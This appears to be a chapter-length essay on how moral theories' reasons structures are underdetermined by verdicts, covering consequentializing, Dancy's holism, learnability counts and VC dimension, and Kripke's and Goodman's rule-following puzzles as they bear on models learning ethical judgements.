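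### Attributes that show up in verdicts

Some differences between reasons structures can be detected from the verdicts. Dietrich and List ask, for each of six attributes a moral theory can have, whether every verdict function that has a reasons structure has a structure with that attribute. If so, verdicts alone can never reveal that a theory lacks the attribute. One of the six is atomism, which depends on how properties combine. Their answers for the other five follow.

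| Attribute | What it means | Does every verdict function have such a structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Only option properties matter | No |
| Universalist | The same properties matter in every context | Yes |
| Agent-neutral | Either what matters doesn't vary with the agent, or no property that matters depends on who the agent is | Yes if it means that what matters doesn't vary; no if it excludes properties that depend on the agent |
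| Monistic | Each option has exactly one relevant property | No, unless made-up properties are admissible |
| Teleological | The weighing relation behaves like "at least as good as" | No, but there may be few plausible exceptions |

In the cake example, whether a piece is the polite choice depends on which other pieces are on the plate. No structure of reasons based only on the pieces themselves gives the right verdicts for both plates, so somebody who saw those verdicts could tell that the theory behind them was not consequentialist in this sense.

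The split answer on agent-neutrality is easiest to see with ethical egoism, the theory that everyone should do what is best for themselves. An egoist can say that Anna's welfare is what matters when Anna chooses and Ben's is what matters when Ben chooses, so what matters varies with the agent. An egoist can also say that the same thing, "the agent's own welfare", is what matters for everybody, although whose welfare that is depends on who is choosing. What Anna should do is the same under both descriptions, and so is what Ben should do.

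A relation that behaves like "at least as good as" has to be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It also has to be reflexive, meaning that everything is at least as good as itself. Dietrich and List discuss an example, inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin, which suggests that it can be hard to tell from circular verdicts whether a theory lacks transitivity. In the example, you should save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment rather than cure one young person of a terminal illness. You should save several billion people from a very slight impairment rather than save the 10,000. But you should cure the one person rather than save the billions, because it would be disrespectful to let someone die to prevent such slight impairments.

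Dietrich and List assign a total welfare of 5,000 to the cure, 10,000 to helping the 10,000 people, and 15,000 to helping the billions. They then add a relational property, "disrespectful", which helping the billions has only when the cure is also available. If every disrespectful option ranks below every other option, and more welfare is otherwise better, a transitive ranking of property sets yields all three verdicts. If the list of properties is fixed, some verdict functions do require an intransitive relation, but Dietrich and List are unsure whether many plausible moral theories do.

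### Whether the difference matters

Philosophers call two theories extensionally equivalent if they give the same verdict on every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a general way to construct such pairs. A utilitarian thinks an act is right because it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Someone else thinks acts are right because they accord with God's will. If she also believes that God is perfectly good and wills us to produce that balance, she agrees with the utilitarian about every act. A Kantian, who thinks right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity, would also agree if he held that an act shows this respect exactly when it produces the greatest balance.

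Most of the debate concerns whether consequentialists can copy the verdicts of their opponents. Marius Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* (2025) explains how consequentializers try to do this. To copy a rule against breaking promises, they first count a broken promise as a bad consequence. This is not quite enough, because two broken promises seem worse than one, yet the rule forbids you to break your promise even if doing so would enable someone else to keep two of his. Consequentializers therefore rank outcomes relative to the agent, so that from each person's standpoint, the outcome in which that person keeps their own promises ranks higher.

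Copying also works in the other direction. A non-consequentialist can reproduce every verdict of utilitarianism by writing a commandment for each type of situation, and can add a principle such as respect for humanity to explain the whole list. Baumann admits that such a list is barely recognisable as a moral theory, and he discusses ways to make it more systematic, such as using Ross's prima facie duties and letting different duties take priority in different cases.

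Some philosophers dispute that consequentialists can copy every plausible theory. Campbell Brown argues that they can't reproduce a theory that allows situations in which every available act is wrong. Dreier replies that such theories aren't plausible. Dietrich and List side with the sceptics, because their own definition excludes even the rule about cake. But they grant that anyone can copy any verdicts by redescribing the options so that each can occur in only one context. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives more importance to whether anyone should consequentialize a theory, assuming that they can.

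Dreier thinks little is at stake between a theory and its copy because he takes them to be notational variants, like the claims that some water is at 100 degrees Celsius and that it is at 212 degrees Fahrenheit. He argues that our notion of a good outcome doesn't have enough content to differ from our notion of what we should choose. If he is right, a theory on which you should keep your promise because that has the best outcome adds nothing of substance to the verdict that you should keep it.

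The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about this step, using a case of Frank Jackson's. Wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, and dreadful things will happen if you raise only the left. You can raise both, but in fact you won't raise the right if you raise the left. Raising your left arm therefore has a dreadful outcome, yet it is also part of the best thing you could do. Some theories imply that you should raise it for that reason. If those theories even make sense, "ought to be done" can be true of an act when "has the best outcome" is not.

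Douglas Portmore objects more directly that moral theories "are in the business of specifying what makes acts right", so two of them can agree on every verdict and still be rivals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he supports this by supposing that the believer became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun. She would have to conclude that torturing them was right, but a utilitarian could accept the same claim about God without changing a single verdict. The two had agreed about every act only because of an assumption about God's will that the believer might give up.

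Baumann also thinks that such theories differ, and he develops Dietrich and List's comparison with science, which goes back to a 1975 argument of W. V. Quine's. He argues that verdicts underdetermine moral theories much as observations underdetermine scientific ones. He rejects the idea that successful copying would turn everyone into a consequentialist, and cites an analogy of Brown's. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue and he builds a blue replica instead, your own house is still red. As Portmore points out, the same reasoning would also turn everyone into a Kantian. Baumann considers Dreier's view a more serious rival, because Dreier takes explanation into account and denies that the explanations differ. He also criticises Dietrich and List for doing little to show that the explanations are incompatible.

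Later in the book this chapter belongs to, *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, Baumann asks what follows for moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Baumann's *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* (2022) had already presented the problem as a sceptical argument against realism. The worry is presumably that if verdicts are our evidence for moral theories, and several theories fit them equally well, we may never know which one is true. A developer's problem is easier in one respect. Even if there is no fact about which moral theory is correct, there is a fact about what a particular network computes, and researchers can look for it in ways other than collecting more verdicts.

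The payment example partly supports each side of the dispute. Weights of +2, +1 and −4 differ from weights of +20, +10 and −40 only in their unit, so Dreier's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit seems right for them. The comparison seems wrong for the other pair of structures, one in which the threat outweighs the promise and one in which the promise stops mattering. These differ on whether you had any reason to pay a man who threatened you, and changing the unit can't remove that difference. Dreier's argument doesn't obviously apply to this pair either, because it concerns the goodness of outcomes and neither structure depends on that notion.

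The difference can also have practical effects, much as it did for the believer who changed her mind. Suppose two models agree on every case, but in one the threat outweighs the promise and the need, while in the other the promise and the need stop mattering once there is a threat. A developer decides that the models are too hard on people who make threats, and reduces the weight of the threat from −4 to −2.5 in both. In the first model, the case with all three features now totals 2 + 1 − 2.5 = +0.5, so paying becomes required. In the second, the total is −2.5, so paying is still wrong.

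## How holism about reasons adds to the structures that fit

In the payment example, if each feature has a fixed weight, the weights fit the table only if the promise and the need count for paying and the threat counts against it. Holists think a feature's weight can change from one case to the next, and that the feature can even switch between counting for an act and counting against it. If they are right, many more structures fit the same labels, and the label for one case may give little evidence about the next.

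### Dancy's holism

*Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) quotes and examines two claims Jonathan Dancy makes about reasons. The first is that a reason in one situation may change or lose its polarity in another. The second is that the reasons present in a case don't necessarily combine by simple addition. Berker uses "holism" only for the first claim and treats the second separately.

Some of the examples involve disablers. If you borrowed a book from someone, that is normally a reason to return it to him, but if he had stolen the book, it is supposedly no reason at all. In other examples the polarity reverses. The pleasure you would get from doing something usually counts in favour of doing it, but when Tyler tortures a cat for fun, his pleasure seems to count against it. Dancy also thinks that a law against an act, which is usually a reason not to do it, can be a reason to do it when the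 law interferes with private life and deserves a protest.

Dancy objects that the pair of scales works like a kitchen scale. A kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever you combine it with, whereas one feature of a case can affect the weight of another (quoted in Tucker 2022, *A Holist Balance Scale*).

Philosophers disagree about how many reasons can vary in polarity. Dancy first claimed that every reason could, but Berker notes that Dancy later allowed a few exceptions, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain. *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity 2002) defends the weaker view that some considerations vary in polarity and others never do. A feature with a fixed polarity gives a learner a starting point, but not much of one if the weights of other features can vary.

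Holists also have to say which features are part of a reason and which are only part of its context. Tsu (2018), in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, argues that Dancy takes this distinction for granted. In Tsu's example, the fact that an act would be a lie is normally a reason against it, but might be a reason for it in a bluffing game. On Dancy's view the game is an enabler, a feature that allows another feature to be a reason but is not part of that reason. Tsu disputes that we can separate reasons from enablers in this way. One could instead say that the whole reason is more specific than "it would be a lie", such as that the act would deceive someone who has not agreed to be deceived. That reason might never change its polarity.

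### Whether verdicts can force a holistic structure

Dietrich and List make this dependence on the choice of properties precise. They define atomism as separability of the weighing relation ⊵, which compares sets of properties. The relation is separable if adding the same further properties T to both sides never changes the comparison:

S ⊵ S′ if and only if S ∪ T ⊵ S′ ∪ T

Here T must not overlap with S or S′, and the relation must be able to compare the sets. Fixed weights that add up are a special case of separability, because T adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out, much as Franklin struck out reasons of equal weight. A theory whose weighing relation is not separable is holistic.

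The bluffing game shows how separability can fail. Suppose you can either tell the truth or lie. In ordinary conversation only the truth is permissible, and in a game whose rules require you to bluff, only the lie is. Suppose also that the only admissible properties are "is a lie" and "is said in a bluffing game". In ordinary conversation the truth has neither property, so the empty set outweighs {lie}. In the game, {lie, game} outweighs {game}, so adding "game" to both sides reverses the comparison. Treating the game as irrelevant doesn't help, because you would then be comparing {lie} with the empty set in both situations and would have to reach the same verdict. With this list of properties, only a holistic structure fits the verdicts.

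With a longer list of properties, fixed weights can give the right verdict in both cases. For example, "deceives someone who has not agreed to it" could have a weight of −2 and "follows the rules of the game" a weight of +1. Dietrich and List's general result has the same form. Some verdict functions have only holistic structures if the list of admissible properties is fixed, but if we may redefine the properties freely, every verdict function that has a reasons structure also has an atomist one.

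The recipe for building an atomistic structure replaces each combination of relevant properties with a single new property, such as "keeps a promise, rewards a threat and does not help anyone in need". Every option then has exactly one relevant property, so there is nothing left to combine. The recipe can turn three yes-or-no features into eight properties, and fifty features into about a quadrillion. A learner gains nothing from this atomism, because the learner would need a separate weight for each combination.

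Their definition of holism is also narrower than the usual one. It covers only changes in how sets of properties compare, and they class changes in which properties matter as relativism. They note that the two are logically independent, though Dancy's description seems to involve both. A disabler could be modelled either way. Both count as holism below, because in both cases a feature's weight depends on the other features present, which is what matters for a learner.

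### Three holistic rivals in the payment example

Structure 1 is the original additive structure, with weights of +2, +1 and −4. In three holistic alternatives, the promise and the need keep their weights when there is no threat, but the threat acts as a disabler. In the formulas, multiplying by (1 − t) removes a reason whenever there is a threat.

- Structure 2: the threat disables the promise only. Paying is required if 2p(1 − t) + n > 0.
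- Structure 3: the threat disables the promise and the need. Paying is required if (2p + n)(1 − t) > 0.
- Structure 4: the threat disables both and also has a weight of −1 itself. Paying is required if (2p + n)(1 − t) − t > 0.

When there is no threat, all four structures have the same totals. The other four rows are as follows.

| Features present | Structure 1 | Structure 2 | Structure 3 | Structure 4 | Label |
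|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | not required |
| Promise, threat | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | not required |
| Need, threat | −3 | +1 | 0 | −1 | not required |
| Promise, need, threat | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | not required |

Structure 2 gives the wrong answer whenever the man both needs the money and has threatened you, because his need still counts and nothing opposes it. So verdicts can refute some hypotheses about disablers. But even if structure 2 had given the right answers, that would not have proved it correct, because fixed weights of +1 for the promise, +2 for the need and −1 for the threat give the same answers as structure 2 in all eight cases.

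Structures 3 and 4 give the same labels as structure 1 in every case, so we can't tell from the labels whether the threat outweighs the other reasons or disables them. If the labels distinguished wrong acts from optional ones, we could tell structure 3 apart, because its totals under threat are exactly zero, but structures 1 and 4 would still match.

The labels also fit a structure in which the threat reverses the polarity of the promise. Suppose the threat has a weight of −1 and turns the promise from a reason for paying (+2) into a reason against it (−2), perhaps because keeping your word to people who threaten you encourages them. The man's need keeps its weight of +1. Under threat, the total is then −1 with neither promise nor need, −3 with the promise alone, 0 with the need alone and −2 with both, so paying is never required. If weights are fixed, the eight labels are enough to establish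 that promises count in favour of paying, but if weights can vary, they establish this only for cases without a threat.

Simplicity does not obviously favour the atomist structure either. Structure 1 needs three weights, while structure 3 needs two weights and a disabler. Someone who thinks of coercion as cancelling obligations will probably find structure 3 more natural.

### Counting verdict functions

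Holism also makes it harder to infer the verdict function from a sample of cases. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible cases, each with one of two verdicts, so there are 2^(2^n) possible verdict functions. With fixed weights, an act is required when the reasons add up to more than a threshold, which is zero in the payment example. Even if the threshold can be any number, fixed weights produce only some of the possible verdict functions.

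| Features | Possible cases | Verdict functions | From fixed weights and a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 |

The share falls from 41% with three features to about 3% with four, and with five it is about one in 45,000.

With two features, the only patterns that fixed weights can't produce are "required if exactly one feature is present" and its opposite. Let the weights be a and b and the threshold θ. If each feature makes the act required on its own, a and b are both above θ. If the act is not required when neither is present, θ is at least zero. So a + b is above 2θ, which is at least θ, and the act must also be required when both features are present. The bluffing game has the first pattern, with "wrong" in place of "required". A lie outside the game is wrong, and so is a truth inside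 it, but a lie inside the game is fine.

Unrestricted holism excludes none of the functions in the table. If a feature's weight can depend in any way on the other features, then in each case we can pick a feature that is present and give it whatever weight produces the right verdict. For the case with no features, we can set the threshold to produce the right verdict. This works even if the weights always combine by addition.

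The same labels therefore rule out more functions if weights are fixed than they do under unrestricted holism. Suppose a learner has seen four labels from the payment example: not required with no features, required with only a promise, required with only a need, and not required with all three features. If the weights are fixed, these labels settle the other four. The promise and the need must each exceed a threshold of at least zero, so together they exceed it too. The threat's weight must be negative enough to keep the total of all three from exceeding the threshold, so the verdict is also "not required" when the threat is present alone or with just one of the others. Under unrestricted holism, the four missing labels remain open, so 2^4 = 16 functions fit.

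With n features, labels for k different cases leave 2^(2^n − k) functions open. If there are five features and 20 labels, 4,096 functions fit. For any unlabelled case, half of these functions return "required" and half don't, so the 20 labels provide no evidence about the other 12 cases.

### How many cases a learner needs

A standard measure of this difference in learning theory is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the size of the largest set of cases that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The larger it is, the more labels a learner can see before they begin to constrain its verdicts on other cases.

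With n features, the VC dimension for fixed weights and a threshold is n + 1. For three features, take the case with no features and the three cases with exactly one. We can choose the threshold to give the empty case either label, then set each feature's weight to give either label to the case with only that feature. These four cases can therefore take all 16 patterns of labels, but no set of five cases can take every pattern, so the VC dimension is 4. For unrestricted holism it is 2^n, because there are 2^n possible cases and they can take any pattern of labels. With fifty features, the VC dimension is 51 for fixed weights and about a quadrillion for unrestricted holism.

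If a learner may choose any function in the class that fits its labels, the number of random cases it needs to guarantee accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. For fixed weights with fifty features, hundreds or thousands of labels can be enough. For unrestricted holism, if all verdict functions are equally likely and all cases are equally common, a learner can do no better than guess on the cases it hasn't seen, so it would have to see 90% of all cases to get 95% of them right.

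These figures apply only to verdicts. A learner that assumes fixed weights could quickly find the right verdict function and still be wrong about the structure, since structures 1, 3 and 4 all produce the same function. The guarantee also has to hold for the least favorable mix of cases, whereas real cases may cluster around a few familiar types.

The figures describe a learner that assumes only holism. Holists claim that weights can change, but nobody claims that they change at random or that all verdict functions are equally likely. It would therefore be unfair to hold all this against Dancy, and it matters what else holists can reasonably assume.

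### Default weights and a limited set of modifiers

Tucker is a holist who thinks the scales are compatible with holism. On his view, anything that can be a reason has a default weight, its weight apart from any context, and an embedded weight, its weight in the case at hand. If the two differ, something in the case must explain why. Enablers and disablers determine whether a feature has any weight, and amplifiers and attenuators, his two kinds of modifier, increase or decrease that weight. The scales then add up the embedded weights, leaving out reasons that derive from others and any weight that would otherwise count twice. In structure 3, the promise has a default weight of 2 and an embedded weight of 2 or 0, depending on whether there is a threat.

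Tucker responds to the kitchen scale example by pointing out that butter does not always weigh the same either. Objects weigh less in space, and slightly less on Earth when the Moon is overhead. But physical weight depends on a limited number of factors, and once these are fixed, so is the weight. He concludes that the weight of a reason can depend on context only in a finitely specifiable way.

To see how much a limit could help, suppose each feature can change the weight of each other feature by a fixed amount, and these changes add up. The total for a case is then the sum of the weights for single features and the adjustments for pairs. Structure 3 has this form, because (2p + n)(1 − t) equals 2p + n − 2pt − nt. The VC dimension becomes 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2, where n is now the number of features. This counts one for the threshold, one for each feature and one for each pair.

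| Features | Fixed weights | Adjustments for pairs | Unrestricted holism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,276 | about 10^15 |

With three features, this modest form of holism is almost as unconstrained as the unrestricted kind. With fifty features, it needs perhaps 25 times as much data as fixed weights, which is demanding but possible.

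However, Tucker's framework does not limit anyone to pairs. It allows second-order disablers, such as the fact that the man was obviously joking, which would stop his threat from disabling the promise. That requires an adjustment for three features at once, and allowing one for every set of three raises the figure for fifty features to 20,876. Adding ever larger sets eventually brings it back to a quadrillion. That number is still finite, so requiring context-sensitivity to be finite doesn't help a learner much. Having few modifiers that act on few reasons at a time does help, but Tucker deliberately leaves the question of whether morality is like that to moral theories.

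Tucker also proposes to "reverse engineer" the weights from verdicts, since our intuitions about permissibility are often clearer than our intuitions about weight. In many kinds of case, it is permissible to give up a lot to save five people, so saving five people probably has a lot of default weight. He admits that this inference is more tentative for default weights than for embedded ones, because an unnoticed amplifier in all those cases would make the default weight seem greater than it is.

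Dalia Drai objects that a holist could explain away any counterexample by inventing the right defaults and modifiers. Tucker replies that these roles are systematic, so a modifier introduced to fix one case will have consequences in many others, and those consequences may be implausible. This reply is good if there are few modifiers and they recur often, but much weaker if each may depend on further conditions, because the holist can then add a condition wherever a consequence looks implausible.

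Even the systematic version doesn't fully determine the structure. In one of Tucker's examples, the total reason to help Bert alone is 10 units, as is the total reason to help Ernie alone, but the total reason to help both is only 18. Tucker suggests that each benefit attenuates the other, so that each weighs 9. Weights of 10 and 8 would give the same total, and so would two constant weights of 10 with 2 units subtracted for the pair. We couldn't distinguish these descriptions using verdicts that depend only on the totals, though symmetry is a reason to prefer Tucker's to the one with 10 and 8.

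Tucker's main argument for holism has a similar feature. If you can save either your wife or two strangers, it seems permissible to save your wife. If each life has a weight of 1, your marriage might double the weight of her wellbeing, or it might be a separate reason with a weight of 1. Either way the total is 2, so the verdict is the same. Tucker prefers the first explanation because of what a loving husband would have in mind. It would be comically awkward for him to think that he should save the strangers if only his wife's wellbeing were at stake, but that he would also lose his marriage. This is a fair argument, but it relies on evidence about motives that a label of "permissible" doesn't contain.

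### Holism governed by principles

Generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge observe that particularists argue for their view mainly by appealing to holism. McKeever and Ridge themselves allow that reasons can depend on context but reject every major particularist doctrine, a position they call "generalism as a regulative ideal" in *Principled Ethics* (Ridge and McKeever 2006).

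Holism about reasons does not imply that there are no principles, as Structure 3 illustrates. "You must pay if you promised or if he needs the money, unless he threatened you" is a principle without further exceptions, even though the weight of the promise changes with the threat. Tucker also denies that holism supports particularism about weight, but his reason is that weight can depend on only a limited number of contextual features.

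If two cases can't differ morally without differing in some other respect, some function must map every non-moral description to a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers on both sides generally refuse to call such a function a principle, because it may be an enormous list full of irrelevant detail that explains nothing. A complete verdict table for fifty features is such a list, and it would be equally useless for teaching a model.

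Short principles are different. Any principle of the form "the act is required if any of these features is present, unless any of those is" gives the same verdicts as an atomist principle in which the exceptions are heavy enough to outweigh everything else together. A learner that assumes principles of this form therefore needs no more labels to learn the verdicts than one that assumes fixed weights. But for the same reason, labels of "required" and "not required" could never show whether the exceptions disable the reasons or outweigh them.

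Principles for cases like the bluffing game have no such twin, but they can still be learnable if they are short. If each principle can be written as a sequence of L yes-or-no choices, there are at most 2^L of them, and the VC dimension is at most L. McKeever and Ridge's view would help most if the true principles were short in this sense, but principles need not be short. Particularists reject the assumption that there are true principles. *Debunking Moral Generalism* (Sukristiono 2025), a recent defence of particularism, argues against both exceptionless principles and hedged ones, such as those that hold "other things being equal". Whether anyone could learn to judge new cases without some pattern to go on is a separate question.

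### Berker's argument about the notion of a reason

Berker objects that particularists allow so much variation that it becomes unclear what they mean by a reason. He is objecting to Dancy's two claims taken together, with the second in the strong form that no finite formula, additive or otherwise, describes how reasons combine into verdicts.

He compares reasons to forces. In Newton's physics, the gravitational force between two particles depends only on their masses and positions, and the total force on a particle is the sum of the individual ones. If each individual force could instead vary with all the other particles, and no formula described how the forces combine, it would be hard to see what it means to say that one particle pulls on another.

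Berker considers several definitions of a reason and argues that particularists can't use any of them. By one definition, a reason for an act is a feature that would make the act right if nothing else were relevant. A promise makes paying required when it is the only feature, so by this definition it is a reason in every case, with or without a threat, and holism is false.

Dancy gives a counterexample to defining a reason as a feature whose removal would make the act less right. Doing something for a friend may be good partly because it expresses your friendship, yet it might be even better to do the same thing for someone who is not a friend. If removing one feature can change the weights of the others, the effect of removing it doesn't measure what it contributed.

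The remaining option is that a reason counts in favour of the act, or of the act's being right, which Berker thinks amount to much the same thing within the weighing model. But this makes sense only if reasons for an act raise its total and reasons against it lower the total. If the rule for combining two reasons squared the weight of the first, a reason against an act with a weight of −3 would add 9 in the act's favour. Berker calls a rule that avoids such results "quasi-additive". He doubts particularists could know that the true rule is quasi-additive while insisting that nobody could write it down.

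This last step seems the weakest. We can know that a function always rises with its inputs without having a formula for it, and perhaps respecting polarity is part of what we mean by a reason. Berker replies that if the meanings of words can give one constraint on the rule, they might give others, until we have a formula. That is possible, but he doesn't show that it would happen.

His constraint excludes some strange structures. Suppose the promise weighs −2, the need −1 and the threat +4, and paying is required whenever the total is *below* zero. This fits all eight labels in the payment example, although every reason has the wrong polarity. If the combining rule were completely free, verdicts could not settle polarity even for atomists. His constraint solves that problem by requiring reasons to push in the right direction.

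Berker's argument does not separate structures 1, 3 and 4, however, because all of them add up weights in the ordinary way. It also does not reduce the number of verdict functions a learner has to consider, since weights that vary freely can produce every function by simple addition. Someone can accept the whole argument and still hold the kind of holism that leaves 2^(2^n − k) functions open.

Berker suggests that particularists might do better to give up individual reasons and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong. There would then be a verdict function for a model to learn, but no structure of reasons behind it to recover. He points out that particularists would also need new arguments against principles, because their existing ones start from claims about individual reasons.

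## The comparison with rule-following puzzles

When the list of yes-or-no features is fixed, we can count the verdict functions that fit a set of labels. Descriptions in ordinary language have no fixed list, because a writer can always mention one more circumstance, such as the size of the debt or the day of the week. Two twentieth-century philosophical puzzles concern learners who have no such list. Saul Kripke's is about what someone means by a word, and Nelson Goodman's is about which predictions a body of evidence supports.

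### Quus and grue

Kripke presented his puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as a reading of Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose you have never added a number larger than 56. The exact figure doesn't matter, because there must be some number you have never reached, as Jackman recounts in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that, given what you meant by "plus" until now, you should have answered 5. Perhaps you meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

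| Sum | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All your past sums fit both functions. You might reply that you were following an instruction to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic then asks what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant "quount", which gives the same answer as counting unless someone made the heap by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. The same doubt applies to any further instruction, because you have used its words only finitely often, and to any explanation an annotator might add to a label.

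The sceptic concludes that no fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. The question is why your word "plus" stood for addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) stress in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that the sceptic's conclusion casts no doubt on the mathematics.

Goodman's puzzle, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is about colours. An object is *grue* if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examined it before then and it is blue. If the date is midnight tonight and people have examined 1,000 emeralds, all of them green, then all 1,000 are also grue. The sample seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that an emerald someone digs up tomorrow will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

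Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before midnight and green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define "green" as "grue if examined before midnight, otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date.

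### A deviant rule about promises

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labelled cases about promises to pay money. No promised sum is above 5,000 pounds, and every label fits the plain rule "keep promises unless threatened". The labels also fit a capped rule, which is the same for sums up to 5,000 pounds but requires you to keep larger promises only if someone *has* threatened you. If you promised a man 6,000 pounds and nobody threatened you, the plain rule requires you to pay him and the capped rule doesn't.

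A label of "required" for this new case would refute the capped rule, but not a similar rule with a cap of 7,000 pounds. Suppose labels for larger and larger sums keep arriving. A learner could assume the plain rule until a label conflicts with it, and then switch to whichever cap fits. If one of these rules is correct and the labels eventually cover every sum, the learner will settle on that rule. But if the plain rule is correct, the learner will never have excluded every cap. Barman and colleagues argue that results about this kind of "learning in the limit" don't answer Kripke either.

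The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect because a moral rule that departs from the plain one outside the labelled cases could be an improvement, whereas nobody thinks addition might really change at 57. For example, if nobody in the 10,000 cases faced ruin, the rule "keep promises unless someone threatened you or keeping your word would ruin you" fits all the labels too, and many people would prefer it. Holists should expect such departures because they think new circumstances can change what a promise counts for. So a developer can't solve the problem just by making a model prefer the rule with the fewest exceptions.

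### Evidence and meaning

Goodman would ask whether the 10,000 labels give us any reason to expect "required" rather than "not required" for the promise of 6,000 pounds. He would assume that we understand both the plain rule and the capped one. Kripke would ask what makes it true that an annotator was following the plain rule, and not the capped one, when she labelled the first 10,000 cases.

The puzzles differ once she labels the new case. If she labels it "required", there is nothing left to predict about it, but Kripke's sceptic can still suggest that she had been following the capped rule all along and has just changed to another. Kripke may have encouraged people to treat the puzzles as one. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* points out that he calls the sceptical problem radically original while also comparing it to the work of Goodman, Hume and others.

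Barman and colleagues distinguish Kripke's argument from general scepticism about induction, but their conclusion for language models mostly concerns evidence. They argue that a model's success on a finite test, even one that goes beyond its training data, doesn't establish that it has learned the rule. Their main example is addition. The models they report on were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from the literature often moved the point of collapse but did not remove it. Barman and colleagues think a model that had learned to add should get worse gradually, as its memory or numerical precision runs out.

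They propose testing whether models can form and apply general rules. One test pairs each of 214 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with a variant that has a different story and different numbers but needs the same calculation. The model has to write down the general function and then apply it to the variant. Unlike a single accuracy score, this separates a model that can't find the rule from one that finds it but applies it badly. But 214 problems are also a finite sample, so by their own argument a model could pass without having learned the rule, and a failure would be more informative than a pass.

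### What fixed parameters settle

A trained network seems to offer an easy answer to the sceptic. Once training stops, its parameters fix its output, or at least the probability of each output, for every input it can take. We can test whether it learned the plain rule or the capped rule by entering the case with 6,000 pounds. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, observe that a fixed feed-forward network, in which signals pass only from input to output, defines a function from features to classifications, and that this function specifies a rule.

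This resembles the dispositional reply, a standard answer to Kripke, which says that you mean plus because you are disposed to give the sum, even for numbers you have never added. Barman and colleagues ask how you know that your disposition is for plus rather than quus. This is less of a worry for a network, because anyone can check its output for 68 + 57. Kripke's own objections are harder to answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* groups them under finitude, systematic error and normativity. The normativity objection is that meaning concerns what you should answer, not just what you will answer.

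The problem of finitude is that dispositions cover only a limited range of cases. Nobody lives long enough to add two numbers with a trillion digits each, so nobody is disposed to give their sum. A network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and room for 1,000 of them can take about 10^5,000 inputs of full length. That number is finite, and the network's parameters don't determine what it would output for longer inputs. If engineers gave it more room, its output would depend on which of several methods they used. To choose the extension that still adds correctly, we would have to assume that the network had been adding. Kripke makes the same point about imagining people with bigger brains.

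This objection has less force in ethics. The payment table has only eight rows, and almost any moral decision can be described in a text short enough for a modern model to process. A network's dispositions could therefore cover almost every case anyone will ever give it.

Systematic error is a more serious problem. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 115 for 68 + 57. We say this person means plus and has made a mistake. But if people mean whatever function they are disposed to compute, then 115 is the correct value of the function this person means, and mistakes of this kind are impossible. The small BERT model whose verdict on a case changed with the woman's name raises the same difficulty. If its rule is the function its parameters compute, it correctly applied a rule on which names matter. A developer needs a standard other than that function to call the output a mistake.

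One candidate standard is what the model would output under ideal conditions, such as its majority verdict over 100 paraphrases of a case. But someone has to decide which rewordings count as paraphrases. A change of name probably counts, while a change of age may not, and we judge this by asking what should make a moral difference. The definition of ideal conditions therefore relies on the standard it was supposed to provide.

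Kripke also argues that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. This works for a pocket calculator, because its designer meant it to add. The teams behind Delphi and ETHICS had no complete moral rule in mind and supplied people's judgements instead. If they intended a model to judge as people do, we still have to ask which rule those people were following, which is Kripke's original question.

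Several recent papers look for something between matching a rule and consciously applying one. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a person who is quiet in a cemetery. The behaviour matches a rule of reverence, but the person may have a sore throat and have never heard of the rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs and conforms both to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and to the rule that slitted pupils do. The paper draws on the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which is based on the causes of the outputs.

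*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) argues that a rule can be built into a system's architecture even if errors prevent most of its outputs from fitting the rule. A system's outputs can also fit a rule that is not built in. Separating the rule from the outputs would make sense of mistakes, and it suggests another explanation for the models' collapse on addition problems. Barman and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the models never acquired the rule, but a model might have the rule and fail to carry it out on long numbers. Both explanations predict the same wrong answers, so researchers need evidence about how the model computes its answers to decide between them.

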